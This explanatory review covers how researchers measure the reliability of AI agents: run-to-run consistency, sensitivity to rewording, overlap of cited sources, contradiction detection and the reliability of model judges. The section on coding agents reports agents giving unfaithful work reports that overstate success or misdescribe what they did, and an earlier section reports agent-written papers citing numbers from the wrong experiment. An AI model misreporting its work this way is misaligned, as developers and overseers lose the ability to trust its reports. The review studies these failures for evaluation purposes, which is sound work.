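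Scores on Humanity's First Exam will be directly comparable only while its questions stay the same. Google reports significant progress on the test over the six months before the launch. It has also opened a competition, running until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If Google adds these to the test, scores could fall without any change in the models.

### Will more capable models make these tests redundant?

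If reliability follows from capability, developers could focus on accuracy and stop measuring consistency separately. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfectly accurate model, which could also express complete confidence every time and never be wrong. They compare it to a classifier that makes no errors and so can't treat one group of people worse than another.

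But they call the argument "practically vacuous" for current agents, which are still far from perfect. They add that a model can do well on a benchmark's original prompts but much worse after minor changes to them, and its accuracy on the originals wouldn't reveal the drop.

Their own data give the objection some support. The four most accurate agents on the dashboard, which solve 75% to 80% of tasks, also have the four highest outcome consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. The other 11 agents show no such pattern. The least accurate scores 0.80, while GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the 11, scores 0.71. Consistency may start to rise with accuracy only once agents solve most of their tasks, although 15 agents are too few to be sure.

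Prompt robustness is less closely tied to accuracy. The agent with the highest robustness score, 0.96, solves only half its tasks, while the four most accurate agents score between 0.84 and 0.90. This suggests that making an agent more accurate does not necessarily make it less sensitive to wording.

The study may already understate what the best agents can do because it doesn't include models released since mid-2026. More recently, GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly answered the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly on about 98% of attempts. A model that is right this often is almost bound to be consistent on those questions. However, an agent often has to get many simple steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time.

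Rabanser and colleagues also consider the opposite objection, that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be perfectly consistent but of little use. They suggest that developers leave out the measures that conflict with an agent's purpose. This is reasonable for varied ideas or different routes to a solution, but it doesn't justify a different refund decision when a customer rephrases the request.

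## Does rewording change what an agent does and looks up?

Rewording a question often changes which documents a system retrieves, which sometimes changes the answer. However, an agent's searches and sources also vary when the prompt stays the same.

### One rewording, two trails

Suppose an agent handles two wordings of the *Homeland* question as follows:

| Step | "Which network did Homeland originally air on?" | "Which network did Homeland premiere on?" |
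|---|---|---|
| Search query | Homeland series original network | Homeland series premiere |
| Page opened | Encyclopedia entry | Preview in a British newspaper |
| Evidence noted | The series ran on Showtime | The series starts on Channel 4 this week |
| Answer | Showtime | Channel 4 |

The trails differ at first by only a few words in a search query, but those words determine which page the agent opens and what evidence it finds. If the agent had opened one more page in the second run, it might have learned that the series came from Showtime and given the same answer both times. A test that compared only the answers would then find full agreement, even though the agent had done different work and relied on different evidence. *TRACE* (2026) raises a similar objection to accuracy scores, which can't distinguish an agent that solves a problem soundly from one that reaches the right answer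 by luck.

The choice of search terms is a likely place for trajectories to split. *DualSpec* (2026) found that a model assigned lower probabilities to the words of its search queries than to those of its page visits, which suggests that more alternatives were plausible when it wrote a query. The split may also come later, as in Zhang and Guo's tests, where the first action stayed much the same.

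### Comparing two sequences of actions

To compare trajectories, researchers usually reduce each one to a list of action types. They then score how similar the mix of actions is and how similar the order is:

| Run | Actions | Mix score | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | search, search, open, open | – | – |
| Rewording 1 | search, open, search, open | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rewording 2 | search, open, open, open | 0.95 | 0.75 |

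The mix score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each run's mix of actions lies from the average of the two. If P and Q are the shares of each action in the two runs and M is their average:

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The divergence is 0 when two runs have the same mix of action types and 1 when they have no action types in common. Searches make up 50% of the actions in the original run and 25% in the run on rewording 2, an average of 37.5%. Opened pages average 62.5%, and the divergence is about 0.05.

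The order score is 1 minus the normalised edit distance. That distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Rewording 1 needs two edits for a length of four, and rewording 2 needs one.

Rabanser and colleagues subtract the divergence from 1, as in the table. Raj and colleagues instead define distance as the square root of the divergence, which would lower the score of 0.95 to 0.78. As a result, mix scores from different papers may not be comparable.

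Neither score depends on what the agent searched for or which pages it opened. In an example from Raj and colleagues, two runs called the same function, but only one filled in an optional setting. Their method recorded only the function's name, so it treated the two calls as identical.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a group of runs on the original prompt with a group of runs on reworded prompts. It can start from any suitable measure of similarity between two trajectories:

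MMD² = average similarity among original runs + average similarity among reworded runs − 2 × average similarity between the groups

Suppose runs within each group have an average similarity of 0.8, while runs from different groups average 0.7. MMD² is then 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. If the average between groups were also 0.8, MMD² would be 0, because changing the wording would add nothing to the variation already present between runs. Testers need at least two runs in each group to calculate MMD².

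MMD is guaranteed to behave like a distance only for certain similarity measures, and one built directly on edit distance may not qualify. Raj and colleagues instead use one that considers every way of aligning two sequences and gives the most weight to the alignments that need the fewest edits.

### Two agents under changed prompts and environments

Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The tasks were 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, 64 data-transformation jobs from Spider2-DBT and 500 requests from BFCL, which tests whether an agent calls the right function with the right values. The agents attempted each prompt three times.

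Prompt changes included paraphrases, back-translations, typos and irrelevant text. Environment changes depended on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, the agent had to fetch the bug report from a simulated issue tracker. On Spider2-DBT, the researchers reordered or translated column headers and changed the format of timestamps. On BFCL, they added decoy functions or changed the required answer format from JSON to XML.

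Output consistency, the pairwise agreement on pass or fail, was generally between 0.75 and 0.90 when only the prompt changed. It fell when the environment changed. The paper gives these figures for the environment changes, with dashes where it states no value:

| Agent and change | Accuracy | Output consistency | Mix score | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, issue tracker | 0.253 | 0.605 | 0.931 | 0.549 |
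| GPT-5-mini, issue tracker | – | – | 0.970 | 0.584 |
| Kimi-K2, XML | 0.001 | 0.345 | 0.601 | 0.571 |
| Kimi-K2, Spider2-DBT | – | – | 0.83–0.86 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini, Spider2-DBT | – | – | 0.96–0.98 | 0.64–0.65 |

Raj and colleagues conclude from the issue-tracker results that the agents chose the right tools but struggled to put them in the right order. Some of the reordering was unavoidable, though, because the agents had to query the tracker before starting on the bug. The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. The paper reports a standard error of 0.165 for the figure of 0.253, but with 500 tasks the standard error should be about 0.02.

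The agent failed very consistently when it had to write XML. Its accuracy was 0.001, so two XML runs would both fail at least 99.8% of the time. Output consistency was still only 0.345 because the calculation also compares the XML runs with runs on the original JSON prompt, many of which succeeded.

The researchers attribute these failures to malformed XML, with mismatched tags and missing brackets. The one failed run they print has a different fault. The agent was asked to write a function call for the area of a triangle, and it tried to use a file-editing tool without a required parameter. It received the same error 18 times and ran out of time after 300 seconds. In the JSON version, it had written the answer with a one-line command. At least some of the failures may therefore come from the harness's editing tool. None of them is evidence of sensitivity to rewording, because the prompt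 asked for a different output.

GPT-5-mini's mix scores on Spider2-DBT are close to 1 because nearly all of its actions in Codex were of one type, running a command. Its order score therefore mainly reflects how long the runs were. If one run has 40 identical actions and another has 26, turning the first into the second takes 14 deletions, and the order score is 0.65. Kimi-K2's actions in OpenHands were more varied, so its lower scores don't necessarily mean that it behaved less consistently.

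### Early and late differences

An ordinary edit distance counts a difference in the first step the same as a difference in the last. Raj and colleagues argue that late differences are more worrying, because an agent often explores at the start of a task but should have settled on an approach by the end. They therefore also calculate a version that gives more weight to later edits.

For example, two four-step runs that differ in one step have an order score of 0.75, whichever step it is. If the steps are weighted 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is 9/10, or 0.90, when the first step differs and 6/10, or 0.60, when the last one does. A weighted score below the ordinary one therefore means that the runs diverged late.

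On Spider2-DBT with reordered column headers, weighting lowered Kimi-K2's score from 0.431 to 0.377. Its runs began with the same exploration and diverged when the agent wrote database code that referred to the columns. A developer could add a check at that stage.

Weighting raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.646 to 0.711, which would normally mean its runs differed early. But when all the actions are the same, the algorithm can place the edits wherever they carry the least weight, and it put 70% of them in the first fifth of the sequence. Raj and colleagues acknowledge this and advise checking how varied an agent's actions are before trusting the result.

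### How many sources do two runs share?

For agents that search, the overlap between the sources cited in different runs is often more informative than the order of actions. If two runs each cite ten sources and share four, they cite 16 distinct sources in total, so the Jaccard index is 4/16 = 0.25. Cosine similarity, another common measure, divides the four shared sources by the square root of 10 × 10, which gives 0.40.

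*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) ran the same prompt repeatedly in the deep research tools of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Even with the most consistent tool, about 70% of the references changed between any two runs. If this means three in ten references recurred, the Jaccard index was 3/17, or about 0.18. The guide suggests treating papers that recur across runs and tools as a high-confidence set. Those papers are a reasonable place to start reading, but they may recur because they rank highly in searches, not because they are better.

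*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* found much lower overlap among ten cybersecurity reports that Google's agent wrote from one prompt. The median report cited 79 web addresses, but two reports typically shared only about two. The study also matched each organisation, product or other entity with the page cited for it. Two reports typically shared four of these matches out of 678, so even when both mentioned the same organisation, they rarely cited the same page for it.

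Agreement depended heavily on the kind of entity. The reports often named the same countries and hacking groups, but their lists of security products and techniques hardly overlapped, probably because there are many more products to choose from. New entities of most kinds were still appearing by the tenth report, so a user could not assume that ten runs had found every product.

### Retriever or writer?

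When rewording a question changes the answer, the cause may be the retriever, which finds the documents, or the generator, the model that writes the answer from them. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates the two. Researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland paraphrased questions from six datasets and had Llama-3.1-8B answer each version from five Wikipedia passages. They turned sampling off, so chance should contribute very little. The system is simpler than an agent because it searches once and doesn't choose further steps.

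They first let each paraphrase retrieve its own passages. They then gave every paraphrase the passages retrieved for the original question, so that any remaining disagreement came from the generator. A model judge scored how far the answers conveyed the same information:

| Dataset | Overlap of passages (Jaccard) | Answer agreement, own passages | Answer agreement, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
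| TriviaQA | 0.325 | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 0.460 | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.524 | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| MuSiQue | 0.366 | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| ELI5 | 0.271 | 62.8% | 74.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.389 | 53.2% | 68.2% |

Paraphrases typically shared two or three of their five retrieved passages. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, giving every paraphrase the same passages cut disagreement from 51.8% to 30.3%, a reduction of about 42%. Across the six datasets, the reduction ranged from 25% to 48%. More than half of the disagreement remained in every case, so a better retriever alone would not have solved the problem. A larger generator might be less sensitive to wording.

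Answers can also agree when the passages overlap little. TriviaQA had the second-lowest overlap but the highest agreement, probably because many pages contain the same well-known fact.

The researchers also trained the generator by rewarding each answer for resembling its answers to other paraphrases of the question. This improved consistency without requiring an answer key, but on its own it would also reward the generator for repeating a mistake. For questions with short known answers, they added a reward for accuracy.

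### Where variation enters a research agent

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, tested where variation between identical runs begins. At each step, their agent, built on Qwen3-30B, wrote a search query, summarised the results and updated its conclusions. They set the temperature to zero for all but one of these activities, which had a non-zero temperature at either one step or all of the first three. They ran each of 20 questions ten times. The search service was designed to return the same results for the same query.

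Randomness mattered most in the first step. At a temperature of 0.5, two runs gave different answers 51% of the time on average when it came in the first step, 37% when it came in the second and 32% when it came in the third. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study of 500 coding tasks by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which identical runs of coding agents also diverged early, within the first few percent of their text.

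This is compatible with the argument for weighting late differences, because Zhai and colleagues changed the agent and measured the effect on its answers, while a weighted edit distance only records where two sequences differ. A late difference may result from a small early one that left the type of action unchanged, such as a different search term.

Averaged over all the settings, two runs gave different answers 41% of the time when the randomness was in the search queries, 45% when it was in the summaries and 49% when it was in the updating of conclusions. Zhai and colleagues call updating the dominant source of variation, but with only 20 questions the gaps are too small to be sure of the ranking.

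Research agents can also disagree when they have nothing to look up. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed identical simulated data to judge whether financial returns could be predicted. For three of the models, two runs on the same data reached different conclusions in 12% to 20% of cases.

In the reports that Zhai and colleagues collected, findings varied more than citations, with average scores of 0.76 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no variation. In the reports from Google's agent, by contrast, sources varied more than entities. This could be because Google's agent searched the live web for an open-ended prompt and cited about 79 pages per report, while the agent in Zhai and colleagues' study used a stable search service, answered specific questions and cited about six.

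Zhai and colleagues then tested two ways to reduce the variation, using a larger model and 20 harder questions. They made the agent write its summaries and conclusions in a fixed format. In the early steps, they also had it draft several sets of queries and keep only those that appeared in every set. Together, these changes reduced the average variation from 0.69 to 0.47 and raised accuracy from 24% to 36%. They report the reduction as 22%, but 0.22 is the absolute drop, which is about 32% of the original value.

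Benchmark averages can hide most of this variation. In *QRAE* (2026), a search agent's success rate on one benchmark had a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points across five complete runs. The gap between two agents can still be too small to show which is better. In *RubricAtlas*, the leading research agent scored 2.0 points more than the runner-up under one judge, but the 95% interval for that lead ran from −0.7 to 4.7 points once the researchers allowed for variation between repeated runs.

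### When is a different path acceptable?

Many tasks have several good solutions. A programmer can often fix a bug in either of two places, so an agent that alternates between them isn't necessarily unreliable. Raj and colleagues propose sorting runs into groups by strategy and measuring consistency within each group. A small trial suggested that this sorting would need more detail than the names of the actions. The number of groups also has to appear beside the score, because if an agent used a new strategy on every run, each group would contain only one run and there would be nothing to compare it with.

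Variation between runs can be useful when someone will pick the best result. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran an agent four times on each of six scientific problems. Routine engineering improvements were similar each time, but on one problem the largest gain depended on an unusual reformulation that the agent found in only two runs. If each run has a 50% chance of finding such an idea, at least one of four runs will find it 94% of the time. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) proposes that results vary most on tasks at the limit of an agent's ability, and that this variation will persist because researchers will give stronger agents harder problems.

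The order in which search results arrive can influence what an agent looks for next, according to *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026). A developer could make the agent send the same next query whatever arrived first, but the agent would then miss evidence whenever different results required different follow-up searches.

Auditors have more reason to want a stable path. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying sequences of actions make it harder to check whether an agent complies with rules. But the rules often don't require an identical path. Suppose a refund agent normally looks up the order, verifies the customer's identity and issues the refund. Swapping the first two steps still follows the rules, but swapping the last two breaks them because the agent issues the refund before verifying the identity. Both runs are two edits away from the normal sequence and have the same order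 score of 0.33, so an auditor should test directly whether verification came before the refund.

Taking the same path matters more when a second run is meant to confirm the first. If an analyst repeats a drug safety review and the agent cites almost entirely different studies, the analyst can't use the second report to check whether the first used its sources correctly. Storing the trajectory and copies of the pages lets someone check the original report without rerunning the agent. Stored pages don't show whether another run would have found a study that contradicted the report, so a high-stakes review also needs repeated runs.

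## How are contradictions between evidence and conclusions detected?

To find contradictions, testers split an agent's report into separate claims and compare each one with the evidence that should support it, such as a cited page or the record of what the agent did. This requires a judge but no answer key, and judges often disagree about whether a claim contradicts the evidence.

### Four places where a contradiction can lie

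| Where the contradiction lies | Example |
|---|---|
| Between a conclusion and its cited source | A report names Channel 4 as the original network of *Homeland* and cites a page that names Showtime |
| Within the report | The introduction gives the series eight seasons and the conclusion gives it nine |
| Between the report and what the agent did | The report describes a comparison of three sources, but the agent opened only one page |
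| Between answers to logically related questions | The agent puts the probability of a revival next year at 0.7 and the probability of no revival at 0.4 |

Each check needs different material. A reader can spot the conflicting season counts from the report alone, but checking a citation requires the text of the cited page, and checking the agent's account of its work requires the trajectory. Finding the conflict between the two probabilities requires asking both questions and comparing the answers.

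Two cited sources may also contradict each other. An agent that reports both accurately has not contradicted its evidence. Some experiments introduce such conflicts to test how agents handle them.

### Checking a report claim by claim

Suppose an agent writes this report about a bus trial in an invented city:

> According to the council, Norvale's electric bus trial ran for 12 months with 40 buses. The operator's press release shows that it cut fuel costs by 30% and that passengers preferred the new buses. I checked the operator's accounts, and they also match the results of the 14-month trial.

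The council's page gives a length of 12 months and a fleet of 24 buses. The press release mentions the 30% saving but not passengers' opinions. The agent's trajectory contains those two pages and nothing else. A tester splits the report into six claims, pairs each with the relevant evidence and labels the pair:

| Claim | Compared with | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trial ran for 12 months | Council page: 12 months | Supported |
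| It used 40 buses | Council page: 24 buses | Contradicted |
| Fuel costs fell by 30% | Press release: 30% | Supported |
| Passengers preferred the new buses | Press release: no mention | Neither |
| The trial lasted 14 months | Earlier claim: 12 months | Contradicted |
| The agent checked the accounts | Trajectory: no accounts opened | Contradicted |

The report contains three distinct contradictions. The 14-month figure conflicts with both the earlier claim and the council's page, but it is one mistake and should count once. The figure of 40 buses should also count once if a report repeats it in its summary and conclusion. Otherwise, a repetitive report would score worse than a concise one with the same errors.

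*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scores citations and internal contradictions separately. The benchmark has 100 research tasks that call for reports with text, images and charts. A model judge extracts each factual statement that has a citation, and a program retrieves the cited page. The judge gives the statement 1 if the page supports it, 0.5 if the page partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't. The judge also looks for factual and logical contradictions across the whole report, and the number found determines the consistency score. Charts get a similar check against their cited data.

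Under these rules, the four cited claims about Norvale would probably score 1, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 50 on the benchmark's 100-point scale. The consistency check should find one problem, the conflict between 12 and 14 months. Neither check would catch the false claim about the accounts, because neither compares the report with the agent's trajectory.

The two scores often diverge in practice, as these four of the nine systems tested show:

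| System | Citation support | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research | 15.0 | 88.5 |
| Manus-1.6 | 45.6 | 92.4 |
| TVIR-Agent with GLM-4.7 | 68.6 | 80.2 |
| TVIR-Agent with Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 51.2 | 76.2 |

Gemini's reports rarely contradicted themselves, but their citations usually did not support their claims. Ma and colleagues suggest that several strong systems scored lower on consistency because longer, more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. Counting contradictions also penalizes long reports, since each extra claim could conflict with another. Publishing the number of claims beside the score would help.

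### Unsupported and contradicted claims

The claims about the 40 buses and the passengers both get 0 for citation support, but they need different corrections. The council's page shows the bus claim is wrong and gives the right number. The passenger claim may well be true, so the agent could look for a passenger survey before deleting it. A single score for citation support can't show how many of an agent's unsupported claims are false.

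Whether missing evidence is a contradiction depends on how complete the record is. Nobody expects a press release to cover everything about a trial, so if it doesn't mention passengers, the question stays open. A trajectory is supposed to list every page the agent opened, so if the accounts aren't in it, the agent did not check them. But if the logging software sometimes dropped entries, the right label would be "neither".

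### Differences that only look like conflicts

Many apparent contradictions disappear once a reader checks what each claim refers to. The Norvale report could be right about the 40 buses if the trial began with 24 and added 16 later. The table gives other examples:

| Difference | Two statements that can both be true |
|---|---|
| Date | The trial had 24 buses in January. It had 40 in December. |
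| Scope | The city has 300 buses. The metropolitan area has 900. |
| Definition | The share of late buses fell by 10 percentage points. It fell by 25%. |

The last pair is consistent if the share fell from 40% to 30%.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, defines contradiction strictly. Two claims contradict each other only if they concern the same object, conditions, time and method of measurement, and can't both be true. The response must also present both as valid, without withdrawing one or offering it as an alternative. The judge has to locate the two conflicting passages, which makes a vague accusation harder to support. In one example, a response identifies an artifact as a bronze *zun*, a type of Chinese vessel, but gives "bronze *ding*", a different type, as its final answer.

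This definition should reduce false alarms, but it may miss contradictions in loosely written reports. If an agent gives two fleet sizes without dates, the judge can't confirm that they refer to the same time. The reader still doesn't know which figure to use, so a tester could record the pair as ambiguous.

### Why long reports produce false alarms

A report with 40 claims contains 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs of claims. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, it will report about eight contradictions that don't exist. If the report also has two real contradictions and the judge finds both, only about one in five of its flags will be correct, even though it is right about 99% of pairs. With 80 claims there are 3,160 pairs, and the expected number of false flags rises to about 32.

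Comparing only claims about the same thing greatly reduces false alarms. If 60 of the 780 pairs concern the same quantity or event, the same error rate produces fewer than one false alarm on average. However, this filter can miss contradictions between claims that use different names for the same thing, such as "the trial" and "the pilot". Checking 40 claims against one cited source each takes only 40 comparisons. A judge can also read the whole report at once, as in *TVIR*, but it may miss a conflict between claims many pages apart.

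Comparing pairs also misses contradictions that only appear when three or more claims are considered together. Suppose a report gives fuel savings of $2 million, maintenance savings of $1 million and total savings of $4 million from these two sources. Any two of these figures are compatible, but the three can't all be right. A set of 40 claims contains 9,880 groups of three, so asking a judge about each group would be impractical.

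When claims are numerical, a program can check them by redoing the arithmetic. Psychologists already use one called statcheck, which recalculates p-values, a measure of statistical significance, from the other statistics reported with them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that statcheck found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers examined.

### How reliable are the judges?

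Model judges are much better at checking whether a report includes something than whether its argument is sound. The two judges in *RubricAtlas* had a kappa of 0.71 for required content. They also looked for ten general flaws, such as missing steps in an argument or overstated causes, for which the median kappa was 0.16 and the highest was 0.29.

The rule closest to internal contradiction requires a report to be consistent about the objects, measures and baselines it discusses. Among 9,196 analytical questions addressed in the reports, one judge flagged violations on 2,481 and the other on 1,896. Both flagged only 875, a quarter of the questions flagged by at least one judge. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.22 for this rule and 0.06 for the rule about how a report treats important conflicts and uncertainties.

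The judges' low agreement on the general rules may be partly because those rules left them to decide what counted as "overstated", while the content checks stated exactly what a report had to contain. The judges also applied the general rules with different reasoning settings, one low and one high, which may explain some of the disagreement. The study did not test these explanations separately. Still, one judge's count of logical flaws is weak evidence unless a person or another judge confirms the individual cases.

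*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the data company Snowflake, reports better results with judges that each specialise in one type of fault. Its logical-consistency judge reads an agent's trajectory and checks whether each step follows from earlier information and reasoning. It also checks whether the agent followed its instructions and recovered from errors, so it covers more than contradictions.

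On trajectories from a web research agent, this judge found 83.6% of the relevant errors that human annotators had marked. Automatically tuning its prompt raised this to 88.8%. On trajectories from a coding agent, tuning produced a much larger gain, from 49.8% to 83.1%, although the test set contained only 16 trajectories. These percentages measure recall, the share of real errors found. They don't account for false alarms, so a judge that flagged every step would score 100%.

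Human agreement with a judge's overall score doesn't show that its contradiction count is accurate. In *TVIR*, the judge and human annotators agreed 70% of the time when comparing two reports' text scores. Those scores also covered writing quality, depth and adherence to the task, so the judge could have reached 70% even if it was poor at finding contradictions.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

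Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific studies. They found that when a paper contained a number that the agent's files didn't support, the agent usually hadn't made it up. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the benchmark's integrity check.

The benchmark's judge mostly found mismatches between the paper and the underlying code and results. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the described method matched the code, and 38% of the checks on whether numbers could be traced to results. They failed only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training but the logs recorded 320.

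The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result described | 158 |
| Present in the files, but for something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, such as a chosen setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agents' records but measured something other than what the paper claimed. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, the share was 81%. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another credited its new method with a competing method's score. A third gave a "multiplier" of 1.57 that matched only the recorded time, in seconds, for a step. The remaining six unsupported numbers were missing from the records, but they may not be inventions, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

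These labels don't distinguish contradicted claims, where the files gave a different value for the experiment named in the paper, from unsupported ones, where the files gave no value for that experiment. The sample also deliberately included many numbers that a program had already confirmed, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents misreport results.

A simple search for reported numbers in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. For example, one paper gave 0.1000 as a result. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting.

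The researchers therefore built a program that checks where a number comes from:

1. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each value in the files.
3. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. It certifies the original number only if the wording matches well enough and scores higher than it does for all ten alternatives.

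Annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers (92%) to be traceable. However, the program certifies only about a quarter of results. In a sample set aside for testing, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong in most of those cases.

Claude Opus 5.5, used as a judge with the same evidence as the annotators, made the opposite trade-off. It recognised 95% of traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers taken from the wrong place. The program accepted seven of all 53 unsupported numbers. In the data not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the program certify the numbers it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

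A second judge also checked the benchmark's integrity verdicts. The original judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave the same verdict all four times on 90% of the criteria. But on a sample of 30 submissions, it passed 6, while the second judge passed 12. A repeatable judge can therefore still be too strict or too lenient.

### False assurances from coding agents

Coding agents often finish with a message about what they changed and tested, and many developers rely on it without reading the code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared such messages with records of the work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. In a sample of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents, they found that 162 (37%) had at least one unfaithful claim, including 100 reports that had more than one.

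A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, so the 37% is not a rate of proven falsehoods. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than two people labelling them independently.

To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, the researchers examined a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Among 339 claims, 69% overstated the success of the work. The rest misdescribed results or actions, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave faulty technical explanations. Because this set includes only claims that users challenged, it probably overrepresents problems users notice easily, such as a fix that doesn't work.

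Many of these reports mixed real achievements with false conclusions. One agent merged code changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still unfinished. Another reported that a new version was running in production and healthy, but the healthy status came from the older version. A judge that looked only for passing tests or a healthy status would have accepted both reports, so it also has to check that the evidence concerns the same version and destination as the claim.

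Agents can also get simple counts wrong. An agent with six items on its to-do list added four and reported a total of 14. In the cases the researchers could trace, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages before a challenged claim was resolved.

Yang and colleagues used these patterns to design FaithDetector, a model judge that compares each claim with the preceding trajectory. They tested it against the same model, GPT-6 Astra, with only a short request to find unfaithful claims:

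| Judge | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of unfaithful claims found |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Short request | 78.8% | 59.7% |

In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed. The annotators accepted the claim. The file had been missing beforehand, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file.

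The 90.9% depends on how common unfaithful claims are. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims, and the published figures imply that roughly one claim in five was unfaithful. If only one in 100 were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, FaithDetector would flag about 87 claims correctly and 222 wrongly out of 10,000. It may also do worse against another team's labels, because the same researchers developed both the detector and the labelling rules.

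### Probabilities that don't add up

The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, because exactly one of them must happen. If an agent gives a *Homeland* revival a probability of 0.7 and no revival a probability of 0.4, the total is 1.1, so at least one answer must be wrong, although nobody yet knows which.

Suppose the agent will pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if there is a revival, and $0.40 for a ticket worth $1 if there isn't. A trader who sells it both tickets receives $1.10 and pays out exactly $1 whatever happens, so the mistake costs the agent $0.10. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. Its system generates sets of logically related questions, collects a model's forecasts and calculates how far they break the rules of probability. Testers can therefore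 score forecasts without waiting for the events.

Other relations between questions give further checks:

| Relation | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later deadlines | P(by June) ≤ P(by December) | 0.30 by June, 0.25 by December |
| Two events, A and B | P(A) + P(B) = P(both) + P(either or both) | 0.5 + 0.4, but 0.3 + 0.8 |
| A condition | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens) | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but the forecast for both is 0.4 |

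The size of a violation can be misleading when an event is unlikely. A probability of 0.4 for no revival implies 0.6 for a revival, which is fairly close to the direct answer of 0.7. If the direct answer were 0.02 and the implied one 0.12, the gap would still be 0.1, but one estimate would be six times the other.

Testers also have to allow for random variation between an agent's runs. If each forecast varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sum of two independent forecasts has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A sum of 1.10 from one run of each question could easily be due to chance. If the averages of five runs still added up to 1.10, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

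The agent may also find different evidence for each question. A search about whether a show will be revived might turn up fan rumours, while a search about whether it will not be might turn up an interview in which the producers rule out a revival. Testers can give the agent the same stored pages for both questions to see whether the conflict remains. They should ask each question in a separate run, because an agent that sees both can subtract its first answer from 1 to get the second.

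## What do agents do when their sources disagree?

Suppose the operator's press release lists 40 buses in the Norvale trial and the council's page lists 24. An agent that retrieves both pages has made no mistake, and has searched more thoroughly than one that found only the press release. It can go wrong only in how it handles the disagreement.

Sources often disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 25% of unambiguous open-domain questions bring up contradictory evidence.

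### Four ways to respond

| Response | Example | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Report the conflict | "The operator gives 40 buses and the council gives 24." | The sources are about equally credible, or the question is a matter of opinion |
| Resolve it with reasons | "The trial used 40 buses. The council's figure of 24 predates an expansion in June." | The evidence shows why one source is wrong or out of date |
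| Withhold a conclusion | "These sources don't establish the size of the fleet." | A decision depends on the answer and nothing retrieved settles it |
| Silently choose one side | "The trial used 40 buses." | The other source is plainly wrong or obsolete, and the reader only needs the answer |

Researchers disagree about the last row. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, had experts label the conflicts in search results for 458 queries and matched each type of conflict with a suitable response. Under their scheme, when one page gives the wrong release date for a television season, a model should state only the right date. A response that presents both dates fails. By contrast, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, mark down any answer that misses a conflict among its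 sources.

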